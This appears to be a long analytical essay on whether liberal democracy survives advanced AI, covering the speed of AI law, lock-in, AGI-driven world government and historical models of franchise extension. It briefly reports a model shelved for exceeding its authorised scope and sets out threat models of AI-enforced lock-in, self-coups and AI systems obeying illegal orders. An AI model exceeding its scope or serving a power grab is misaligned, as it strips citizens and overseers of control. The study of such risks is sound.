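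Hammond also expected the largest models to be easy to control. So far this looks too optimistic. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

There is less evidence about authority. The White House and six technology companies signed an accord in September that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord gives private bodies a large part in overseeing AI, as Hammond predicted, although the government invited them to do so. The developments that would strongly support his thesis, such as failing agencies and a move to private courts, do not begin until 2032 in his forecast. His technical forecasts have been fairly accurate, but that does not yet confirm his political ones.

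### How long Britain took to respond to industrialisation

Speed matters for this view because institutions usually adapted slowly to the earlier technologies they survived. In the Center for Humane Technology's interview *The Narrow Path*, Hammond expects AGI to bring an institutional transition as large as earlier ones but much faster. Britain industrialised first, so its record gives some idea of how long a parliamentary government can take to adapt.

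In 1771, Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford that became a model for later factories. Workers waited decades for much of the benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only about 12%. Wages grew faster than output per worker over the rest of the century.

Parliament's response was slow too.

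| Law | Year | Years after Cromford |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on apprentices' hours in cotton mills, with unpaid local visitors to check them | 1802 | 31 |
| Factory Act limiting children's hours in textile mills, with four paid inspectors | 1833 | 62 |
| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 76 |
| National insurance against sickness and, in some trades, unemployment | 1911 | 140 |

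A child who started work at Cromford at the age of eight would have been seventy when the government appointed its first factory inspectors.

The British delays reflected a lack of political will at least as much as an inability to act. Parliament could act quickly, as it did in 1799 when it took about a month to ban workers from joining together to demand higher wages. But most factory workers could not vote, mill owners had friends in Parliament, and many politicians believed that the state should leave contracts alone. Faster drafting would therefore not have brought the Factory Acts forward by many years. For AI, this suggests considering who would gain from delay, as well as how quickly a legislature can work.

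### The speed of AI law

AI law has come much sooner than factory law did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four years later, in July 2026, Illinois enacted an audit requirement for AI developers. But the requirement applies only from 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed it. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double four and a half times in that period, and auditors would begin work on systems about 23 times as capable as those legislators had in mind.

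That figure depends heavily on the assumed pace. Over the same 18 months, capability would rise 64-fold if it doubled every three months, and less than fivefold if it doubled every eight. The four-month estimate is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures mostly on software work. METR considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and the trend could slow down or speed up.

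Danger does not rise in step with capability, and most users adopt new systems slowly, so even an accurate figure would not mean that the law was 23 times out of date. Developers may also prepare for audits before they become mandatory. An auditor in 2028 would examine the models of 2028, just as a restaurant inspector checks today's kitchen under an old hygiene law. The comparison is more useful as a warning about what can happen between the vote and the first audit, when the law does not yet bind anyone.

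Laws that contain fixed technical numbers go out of date faster. Legislators sometimes identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. In *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a reply to Hammond, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends this test as simple and robust, and says that its mistake is to include models that turn out to be weak. But it can also miss powerful ones. Bullock and colleagues report that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, 18 months after a model only just met the threshold, a developer could match it with about a fifth of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model. Legislators would need to let a regulator lower the threshold or add a test based on what models can do.

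### Whether governments can keep up

General rules avoid some of this problem. A law that makes developers pay for harm they carelessly cause applies to next year's models without amendment. Hammond warns against comprehensive statutes while the basic categories are still changing, although he thinks Congress will need to legislate at a pace last seen under Franklin Roosevelt. Mowshowitz doubts that Congress could do so, but thinks it could get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react largely without it.

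This is probably the most realistic plan for a slow legislature, but it would shift many decisions from Congress to the president and the agencies, giving voters a less direct say in them. General rules also leave details to courts, which may take years to decide a case and usually act after the harm, a delay that is much less tolerable for an AI-designed virus than for a faulty product.

Agencies can use AI too. Hammond (2023) argued in testimony to Congress that governments face a greater risk from adopting AI too slowly than from adopting it. An agency with capable AI could read every comment on a proposed rule, or check every company's accounts instead of sampling a few. If regulators improved at the same rate as the companies they regulate, a 23-fold rise in capability would not leave them 23 times further behind.

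Governments must also be able to use the technology they have. Bullock and colleagues describe a field trial in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's warnings, a problem that better models alone would not have fixed. Bullock and colleagues also surveyed more than 1,000 uses of AI in the American government. Most helped officials process data or make predictions, and none involved agents that could carry out varied and complex work on their own. The survey data date from 2023 and 2024, so officials may now use AI more ambitiously.

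Hammond would remove some of the rules that slow government's adoption of AI, because he thinks extra layers of process and oversight raise the risk of systemic failure. Mowshowitz accepts that some of these rules do harm but thinks failure would be inevitable without any of them. Both could be right about different agencies. A weather service can experiment freely, but a police force that automates arrests without oversight might quickly push the country out of the corridor and into despotism.

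Legislatures can also act quickly in an emergency. In March 1933 Congress took a single day to pass a law to rescue American banks. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 took six days from introduction to royal assent. A dramatic AI accident could lead to equally quick action, so the 18-month wait in Illinois is not a limit on how fast a legislature can act.

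But when a legislature acts this quickly, its members have little time to read the bill or hear objections, and the executive usually drafts it and receives the new powers. Its drafters are also likely to have the last disaster in mind. In *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond argues that Americans overreacted to terrorism after 2001, and that the security measures outlasted the fear and were even put to new uses against domestic threats. The government used one section of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015.

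Emergency powers over AI could do more lasting damage, because they might give the executive control of the systems it would need for a self-coup. Germany's emergency decrees of 1933 are the standard example of a government using such powers against its opponents. Hammond himself expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian measures if they suddenly recognise AI as a threat to their sovereignty. A state that had fallen far behind could then go from having too little authority to having too much within a few months. Expiry dates are the usual safeguard, but they work only if legislators are willing to let powers lapse. Congress gave 16 sections of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

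## Whether continuity is the right aim: designed new institutions and lock-in

Some philosophers doubt that keeping today's institutions running is the right goal, though most people who worry that governments will fall behind AI want governments to catch up. Nobody designed parliaments or property law for a world with superintelligence, and a society that chose its institutions afresh might choose better ones. But it might also choose worse ones, which later generations might never be able to undo if AI systems enforced them.

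### The case for continuity

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) include continuity in a list of aims for governing the arrival of superintelligence. They look for aims that people of very different politics could share, so they do not rely on a defence of liberal democracy. They ask for "a reasonable degree of continuity" both to keep enough order for people to make deals about an uncertain future and to "prevent concentration and permutation from being unnecessarily large".

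Concentration means that wealth or power becomes less equally distributed, until in the extreme case one person holds it all. Permutation means that people change places in the distribution, so that someone's position before the transition is a poor guide to their position afterwards. A sudden rise in machine intelligence could cause both, for example by moving income from workers to owners of capital, or by enriching some investors and ruining others.

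Countries would gain from agreeing to share the winnings now, while nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. Homeowners gain from fire insurance in much the same way. Bostrom and colleagues think this is also true of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although both options average one life. But an agreement to share works only if some institution can enforce it on the winner, so some institutions have to last through the transition.

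Continuity appeals less to people who are badly off, because if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average and the rich would lose. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, not a few poor people trading places with a few rich ones. The insurance argument is stronger because it applies to rich and poor alike. But it also applies to dictatorships, whose subjects need order and enforceable agreements too, so it supports preserving liberal democracy only in countries that already have it.

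### Rules that might stop working

Other aims on the same list are in tension with continuity. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to adapt laws and norms, and to change constitutions and make global agreements much faster than treaties normally allow. If the world could not otherwise prevent a catastrophe, such as the spread of a cheap doomsday weapon, they want drastic measures to be possible, which might include intensive global surveillance or a single world authority.

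Some familiar rules depend on facts about people that AI could change. The law allows many transactions because both sides agreed to them, but agreement would be a much weaker justification if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that courts might then accept a person's consent only if that person had a capable AI adviser. They also ask whether political participation would keep its value if a superintelligence understood people's interests better than voters could express them. This question leaves out another use of voting, which is to remove rulers. Citizens would still need to be able to do that if a government predicted their wishes perfectly but ignored them.

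Bostrom and colleagues also propose a voting rule for a society in which voters can copy themselves. Each voter who created another eligible being would have to share their vote with it. Someone who made 999 copies would leave all 1,000 with a thousandth of a vote each, so copying would bring no voting advantage. The rule would also cover human children, so an only child would end up with a larger share than a child with five siblings. A country that adopted this rule by lawful amendment would keep full legal continuity but give up the principle that citizens have equal votes.

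### Viatopia

MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, proposes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that redesign should aim for a "viatopia", a society on track for one of the best possible futures, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a teenager who has not chosen a career can see that a good education will help, people who disagree about the ideal society can agree to seek wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and ways of avoiding war. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time.

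MacAskill rejects planning a perfect society in detail, because each generation's utopia has looked terrible to later ones. The philosopher Karl Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, a government might have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so that society can become safer and wiser.

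Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that much of this programme is already liberal. In their interview with Forethought, however, they favour improving institutions at the margin over designing an end state, and they worry that such proposals would become illiberal in practice. A reader of MacAskill's newsletter objected that people have never agreed on where society should go and are unlikely to start now. If they cannot agree, whoever steers society towards viatopia will have to overrule somebody. MacAskill mentions one way to reduce this problem, the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that many communities could each pursue their own ideal, with everyone free to leave and no community allowed to impose its ideal on the rest.

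### A gamble on a better society

Goldstein and Salib test viatopia with an example. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The attempt would have a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the greatest value physically possible. If people instead kept their liberal institutions, they would be certain of a society worth 45% of that value.

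| | Chance of success | Value if successful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing power | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Keeping liberal institutions | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Keeping liberal institutions, pessimistic case | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The choice is a problem for viatopia because of how the notes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of MacAskill's essay, formally define the term. A viatopia must have an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In the example, only seizing power offers any chance of reaching 50%, so a person who cared only about reaching that threshold would seize power. Goldstein and Salib are not sure what MacAskill's view recommends. They would keep the liberal institutions even in the pessimistic case, because no threshold matters to them.

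The calculation treats a failed seizure as worth nothing. If failure left the liberal society as it was, the gamble would be worth 46%, slightly more than the certain 45%. But the gamble breaks even only if a failed attempt leaves a society worth at least 43.75%, and people who try to end democracy by force rarely do so little damage. If failure is worth nothing, the group would need a 90% chance of success to match the liberal option, or 30% in the pessimistic case. Because the percentages are invented, the example can't establish how good a liberal future would be, but it does show how confident the group would have to be. People planning to seize power are poor judges of both their chances and their own morals.

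MacAskill does not seem to have answered the example, which appeared seven months after his essay, but his definition of viatopia suggests two replies. First, he defines the best feasible outcome as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, while Goldstein and Salib measure against the physical maximum. If the best feasible outcome is worth less than 90% of that maximum, a society worth 45% of the maximum is already a viatopia. Second, his definition uses expected value, and a society about to attempt the seizure has an expected value of only 10%. He too would probably keep the liberal institutions.

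MacAskill also defines an outcome as a society's whole history. Someone could therefore hold that if a dictator seized power to create a future, that future could not count as near-best, however pleasant it became. MacAskill raises this view without committing himself to it.

Bostrom and colleagues give a further reason for spreading power widely. They calculate that once the world economy reached 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. Generosity would then be so cheap that the main danger would be a ruler who gave nothing. Spreading power reduces that danger because only some of the people with influence need to care about the poor, so the poor don't depend on one ruler's character.

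### The long reflection

Before viatopia, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that many centuries of reflection would be worthwhile.

Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies do not stay the same for centuries. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so radical change would arrive long before anyone had finished preparing for it. Preventing that change might require bans on AI development and space settlement. They also argue that liberal societies already reflect on what is valuable through elections, debate and markets, and ask what new process the proposal would add.

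MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia and notes that superintelligence could shorten it greatly. A shorter reflection would answer the objection about growth only if AI speeds up reflection more than it speeds up the economy. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in just ten years of reflection.

An AI system might instead do the whole job in an hour. Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if it reached conclusions that most people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI had to persuade them, it might fail. An AI persuasive enough to succeed would raise the problem about consent, because their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right. A Forethought podcast discussion considers another danger, that people would reject moral reasoning that seemed weird to them and so make something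 mediocre permanent.

### From an AGI project to a world government

New institutions might also appear before anyone had agreed on a design. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that describes its conclusions as weakly held, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government. The project has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other states, stop rivals from catching up and take control of resources in space, after which it would give power back only if it chose to.

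A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government can take it over. A project run by one state has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they received access to the AI. A group of allied governments would be harder to stop because it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire supply chain for chips.

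Forethought still thinks the risk of world government makes an alliance more desirable, because its members could oppose any one government that became authoritarian. It would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. Forethought argues that representing 100 million people instead of one ruler is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one. Counting in orders of magnitude makes some sense as a rough measure of the variety of moral views, since the second person adds more variety than the hundred-millionth. It is a much less convincing measure of fairness, because it makes excluding most of humanity look minor.

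The note also proposes fixed voting shares, so that no country can gain power by rapidly creating new citizens. Suppose one country has 300 million people and three votes, and another has 100 million people and one vote. If the second grows to 900 million while the first stays the same, each citizen of the first will have nine times the voting weight of each citizen of the second. The note acknowledges this problem and recommends that the arrangement be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years. It cites Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements.

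Member states could create such a project by treaty without violating their constitutions. But their voters, who could still remove their own governments, might have no way to remove the project's board. The deadline is the most fragile part of the plan. Unlike Intelsat, which had no army, the board might be stronger than any government that wanted to hold it to the deadline. The deadline would be more credible if the AI systems stopped obeying the board when its term ended.

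### How lock-in would work

AI systems that enforce a deadline could enforce other rules too, perhaps permanently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years or longer. They say lock-in happens when the number of likely long-term outcomes falls sharply. They make few claims about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

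An institution designed to last would first have to preserve its goals. People can still read the Bible, but they cannot ask the people who wrote it about technologies that did not exist at the time. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that understood its founders' aims and consult it about each new case. It could also correct errors in its digital records by keeping several copies. Suppose it keeps three copies of a record and each year resets them all to match the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error at a given point each year, the majority will be wrong at that point about once in 3,400 years. With five copies, that becomes about once in 100,000 years. Keeping the copies on different continents protects the record from local disasters.

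The AI systems would also have to keep following these goals, but learning about the world might gradually change what they aim for. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. It could also regularly return its working systems to a state it had already tested. If a philosophical argument made the systems disagree, the institution could forbid them to consider that argument.

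Finally, the institution would need to have no serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues describe four things that have destabilised governments and explain why they might not threaten a dominant institution with AGI.

| Source of instability | Past example | Why it might no longer matter |
|---|---|---|
| Other states | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world authority would have no foreign enemies |
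| Ageing and death | Successors changed the policies of communist rulers | AI systems need not age or die |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution could use or suppress new inventions |
| Revolt | Soldiers joined coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and watch everyone else |

One cited analysis suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, so ageing may have protected citizens less than people assume. Soldiers' willingness to change sides has probably protected them more.

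Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and dominance are solid, but are less sure that developers could give AI systems the right goals and prevent all drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by stopping economic and technical progress. They also do not think anyone would have to choose permanence at the start. A government might seek a few decades of stability to protect people from rapid upheaval, then extend it to centuries as the technology improved.

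### Whether one institution could become dominant

Goldstein and Salib answer that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, so the question is how one could arise. They argue that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create such an institution, using AI systems to enforce a compromise between their values. Goldstein and Salib see little reason for people in a plural society to accept this, since contracts and legislation already let them make commitments of whatever length and strength they want.

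The historical part of this reply is weak. A world government has not been technically possible for long, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, so its absence so far is weak evidence about a world with AGI. The argument about agreement is better, at least within a country. But rival nuclear powers have no court above them to enforce a contract, and might want an AI-backed treaty for that reason. The argument also doesn't apply to the path in Forethought's note, where a project becomes dominant before anyone else has agreed to it. Plural institutions could prevent that only if they still had the power to stop the project.

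Goldstein and Salib also doubt that locking in people's values would do as much harm as others fear, because markets can serve people well even when people are selfish. They accept that this is less reassuring if a good life requires things like real friendship or art, beyond getting what one wants. It is also no comfort if the institution that lasts forever is a dictatorship without free markets or elections. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that liberals' reasons for valuing freedom extend to future people. If so, liberals should object to a system that future people could never change, even one that made them rich.

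### Making democracy permanent

Lock-in could protect a democracy as well as a tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those it approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, AI systems might refuse to help a president who cancelled an election, but still carry out any lawful policy the voters chose. Some lock-in may be necessary, since without it a democracy might eventually be replaced by a dictatorship that locks itself in.

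But someone would have to tell the AI systems what counts as a democracy. If the American founders had done so in 1789, their systems might still be enforcing slavery and keeping women from voting. Letting a simple majority revise the definition would avoid this, but it would also allow a majority to take the vote away from its opponents. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Dickens imagines an AI that nobody could retrain to abandon democracy. This raises the same dilemma, because such an AI would also block any better system people might discover.

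Germany has a mild version of such a safeguard. Its 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, but the final article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution by free decision. If the ban became a serious mistake, judges and officials could also stop applying it. AI enforcement might remove that last resort, so the rules would need to include a lawful way to change them from the start. They could, for instance, require large majorities in three votes held ten years apart to change the basic protections. A later generation could then correct the founders' errors, while a temporary majority would have little chance of ending free elections. A large majority that still wanted to give up democracy at all three votes would succeed, and any rule strong enough to stop it would also stop a majority that had found a better system.

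## Does democracy depend on citizens being needed as workers and soldiers?

Rules for amending a constitution protect citizens only while the people in power have a reason to follow those rules. Goldstein and Salib argue that elections supply that reason, because a leader who needs a majority must please most voters. Writers who expect citizens to lose their leverage reply that elections have lasted because rulers needed people to work and fight, and that AI could end this need. Their explanation can be partly tested against history, since governments' need for workers and soldiers has changed a good deal over the last two centuries.

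### Why a promise was not enough

The best-known explanation of why elites share power comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). During the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled Europe's governments began giving the franchise, or right to vote, to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson think the rich did this to prevent revolution, and that smaller concessions, such as payments to the poor, would have failed because nobody could trust the rich to continue them.

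A set of lecture slides, Acemoglu's *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), contains a simple version of the model. A country has a rich minority, which governs, and a poor majority. A revolution always succeeds, and afterwards the poor share everything the country produces, but the fighting permanently destroys part of the economy. If θ is the share of income that goes to the rich and μ is the share that a revolution would destroy, the poor gain from revolt when

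θ > μ

Suppose a country produces 100 a year and the rich receive 60. If a revolution destroys 40, the poor end up with 60 instead of 40, so they gain by revolting. If it destroys 90, they end up with 10, so they are better off accepting a very unequal society.

In the first case the rich would prefer to prevent a revolution by giving the poor money. Suppose taxes can transfer at most 25 a year to the poor without doing too much harm to the economy. That would give the poor 65 a year, more than the 60 they could get from a revolution. But they can threaten revolt only in some years, for example when a recession has brought crowds onto the streets, and the rich will stop paying once the crowds go home. If the threat arises in one year out of five, the concessions bring the poor an average of only 45 a year, so they do better to revolt while they can. The vote solves this problem because the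 poor, as the majority, can keep the tax in quiet years too.

Oddly, this reasoning implies that the poor may be less likely to gain the vote when they can threaten revolt more often. If they could do so in nine years out of ten, temporary concessions would bring them an average of 62.5, and the rich could keep control. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without letting voters control the government, while Britain and France extended the franchise.

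Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats the poor as a single player, and Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticises them for ignoring the problem of collective action. One person who joins a revolt barely changes its chance of success but risks prison or death, so a revolt that would benefit nearly everyone may never start. A government that could identify the first few organisers would therefore be much safer than the calculations above suggest.

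### What AI would do to the threat of revolt

The condition θ > μ does not include work, so people who can overthrow a government have leverage even if nobody wants to employ them. Being needed still matters indirectly, because strikes make it harder for a government to resist the population, and soldiers may refuse to fire on civilians.

AI could raise both the share of income that goes to the rich and the share that a revolution destroys. The first would rise if income moved from wages to the owners of AI, which would make revolt more attractive. The second could rise because the owners of an AI company could delete its models or lock the rebels out of them, whereas rebels who seize a farm can usually go on farming it.

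| | The rich receive 60 of 100 | The rich receive 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revolution destroys 40%** | The poor go from 40 to 60 | The poor go from 5 to 60 |
| **Revolution destroys 90%** | The poor go from 40 to 10 | The poor go from 5 to 10 |

If AI raised both numbers this far, the poor would still gain from a revolution that ruined nine tenths of the economy, because they would have little to lose. On these assumptions, extreme inequality makes citizens more dangerous to the elite, so automation does not end the pressure on the elite to make concessions.

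The assumption that revolutions always succeed matters a great deal. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, also lets the elite choose repression, which makes sense for them when it leaves them better off than giving up power would. If a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing, they need at least a one in twelve chance of winning to make revolt worthwhile, even in the table's most tempting case, where they could go from 5 to 60. Automated police could push their chances below that.

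Goldstein and Salib answer that technology might strengthen citizens instead. They cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that new technologies may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Leaders would then have more reason to fear the public. Goldstein and Salib find it hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Von Knebel reports little correlation between widespread gun ownership and democracy. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but it still took NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the deterrence argument reply that citizens need not be able to win, as long as fighting them would do the government enough harm. That is reasonable for rifles or drones, but less so for a weapon such as an engineered virus, which would kill the rebels' own supporters and leave them nothing to take over. A few fanatics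 might use one anyway, and a frightened government would probably respond with more surveillance rather than more rights.

### Britain's reforms

The British record fits the theory fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced a reform bill in 1831, soon after farm labourers rioted across southern England. Grey opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later matched these riots to 244 English constituencies and found that those with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831.

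Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss Britain's later reforms. In the 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to give the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. A recession followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Reform Act of 1867 then raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and another in 1884 doubled it. As their model predicts, a proposal that had failed in calm years passed after unrest, and higher taxes followed, rising from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927.

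The Act of 1832 fits the basic model less well. It produced an electorate of 813,000 in a population of about 24 million and left most of the rioters without a vote. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters has no value as a commitment, so the Act should not have satisfied the rioters. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform.

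Party politics is another possible explanation. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 Act and may have hoped the new voters would reward them. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the Act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in their rural strongholds. The party lost the next election. This is not conclusive, because politicians can misjudge voters, but a party looking only for votes would be unlikely to have chosen those terms.

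Lizzeri and Persico's *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* (2004) puts more weight on what the elite could gain. It argues that, as in selectorate theory, a larger electorate gave politicians a reason to provide public goods such as clean water, which many rich people also wanted. If this explanation is right, part of the elite would still have a reason to keep elections after the threat of revolt had gone.

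### Concessions and mistakes elsewhere

Elites sometimes conceded democratic reforms after revolutions in other countries. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (Naked Capitalism, 2015) notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany came shortly before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes a systematic test in its review of Acemoglu and Robinson's Nobel-winning research. Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that revolutions elsewhere had a large effect on governments' decisions to extend the vote.

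The evidence from more recent cases is mixed. Haggard and Kaufman examined about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, and in more than half of them found the kind of conflict over wealth that the model describes. The model does not explain the rest, including several in communist countries, which had no rich property-owning class to tax.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman questions whether rulers usually choose democracy at all. He studied 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Large popular protests preceded at least three quarters of them, but he concluded that rulers had deliberately chosen democracy in only about a third and had lost power through mistakes in the rest. Argentina's generals, for example, started a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost it and had to allow elections the following year.

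The Academy objects that Treisman counts almost any decision that better information might have improved as a mistake. He also ruled out deliberate choice whenever one group of authoritarian leaders had replaced another before the transition, which happened in 49% of his cases. Both criticisms are fair, and the true share of deliberate reforms may well be higher than a third. But if mistakes mattered even half as much as Treisman thinks, AI could make new democracies less likely. Rulers with good AI advisers might make fewer mistakes, and they would survive more of the mistakes they did make if their security forces could not change sides.

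Boix, whose work von Knebel summarises, argues that elites accept democracy more readily when incomes are fairly equal and capital can easily leave the country. Inequality therefore has opposite effects in the two theories, giving the poor more reason to revolt in one and the rich more reason to resist democracy in the other. A very unequal AI economy could have more conflict over democracy, and the outcome would depend heavily on which side the security forces took.

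### Soldiers and the vote

Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. Von Knebel cites an explanation by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni that resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's. A government can promise its soldiers land or pensions and break the promise after the war, but soldiers who can vote have a way to enforce it. Governments also needed taxes to pay for their wars, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return.

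The timing of voting reforms is hard to interpret because wars cause unrest as well as a need for soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, but its leaders had also just watched the Russian Revolution. Sweden helps to separate the two explanations because it stayed out of the First World War. Its Conservatives still gave way on democratic reform in 1918, amid an economic crisis, mass protests by workers and news of revolution in Russia and Germany. Fear of revolt explains this better than the need for soldiers does.

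Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratisation, partly because armed populations are no more democratic than others. This argument seems to underestimate unarmed crowds. The protesters in Hyde Park and Stockholm did not need rifles to alarm their governments, because strikes could stop the economy and troops might refuse to fire.

Cases in which armies shrank are more informative about the future. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, while accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of the three took the vote away from the people it no longer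 needed as soldiers.

This is probably the best historical evidence that democracy can outlast one of its causes. But these governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and on volunteers for a smaller army. AI could weaken all of these forms of dependence within a few years.

### Taking the vote back

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* cannot settle whether democracy would survive a rapid rise in machine intelligence, because its model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000). In their model, democracy taxes the rich more heavily than dictatorship does, which gives them a motive to overthrow it, and democracy is harder to sustain in very unequal countries. Voters might promise low taxes to avoid a coup, but the rich have as much trouble trusting that promise as the poor had trusting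 promises from the rich.

The Academy gives some reasons why democracy nevertheless tends to last. Once people can vote, they build parties and trade unions that would lose a great deal in a coup, and they gain more control over the army. All 27 countries that one dataset classes as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. Several of them, including Germany, had been dictatorships in between, so the figure reflects recovery as much as survival.

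AI would weaken some of these protections more than others. Trade unions would lose most of their strength in an economy without workers, while parties could survive as long as elections did. A coup would still need many people's help, which would protect citizens even if nobody needed their labour, unless AI systems that obeyed illegal orders had replaced those helpers.

### Whether wealth protects democracy

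AI could make a country very rich, and rich democracies have rarely fallen. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. A democracy with a yearly income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 dollars, had roughly a one in eight chance of falling each year. No democracy fell with an income above $6,055 per person, Argentina's level in 1975. Wealth seemed to help democracies survive once they had begun for other reasons, perhaps because people who are already comfortable have less to gain from fighting over a larger share. Przeworski and Limongi did not think that growth turned dictatorships into democracies.

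The record is less conclusive than it sounds, because democracies above that income had accumulated only a little over 700 years between them. Even if each had faced a 0.2% risk of collapse every year, which adds up to 18% over a century, there would have been about a one in four chance of seeing no collapse.

Democracies have also failed since then. Thailand's army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, when incomes there were around the threshold. In 2020 V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary was far richer than Argentina had been. Hungary had no coup, but the governing party used its majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution and the electoral law, which preserved legal continuity while weakening functional continuity.

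Comparing rich countries with poor ones can also mislead. Denmark's long history of law and self-government may explain both its wealth and its democracy. In 2009 Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues instead compared each country with itself over time and found that income did not predict either the start or the end of democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counts this as evidence against the theory that prosperity leads to democracy. It also cites a study of 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, in which income per person tended to fall before a country became democratic.

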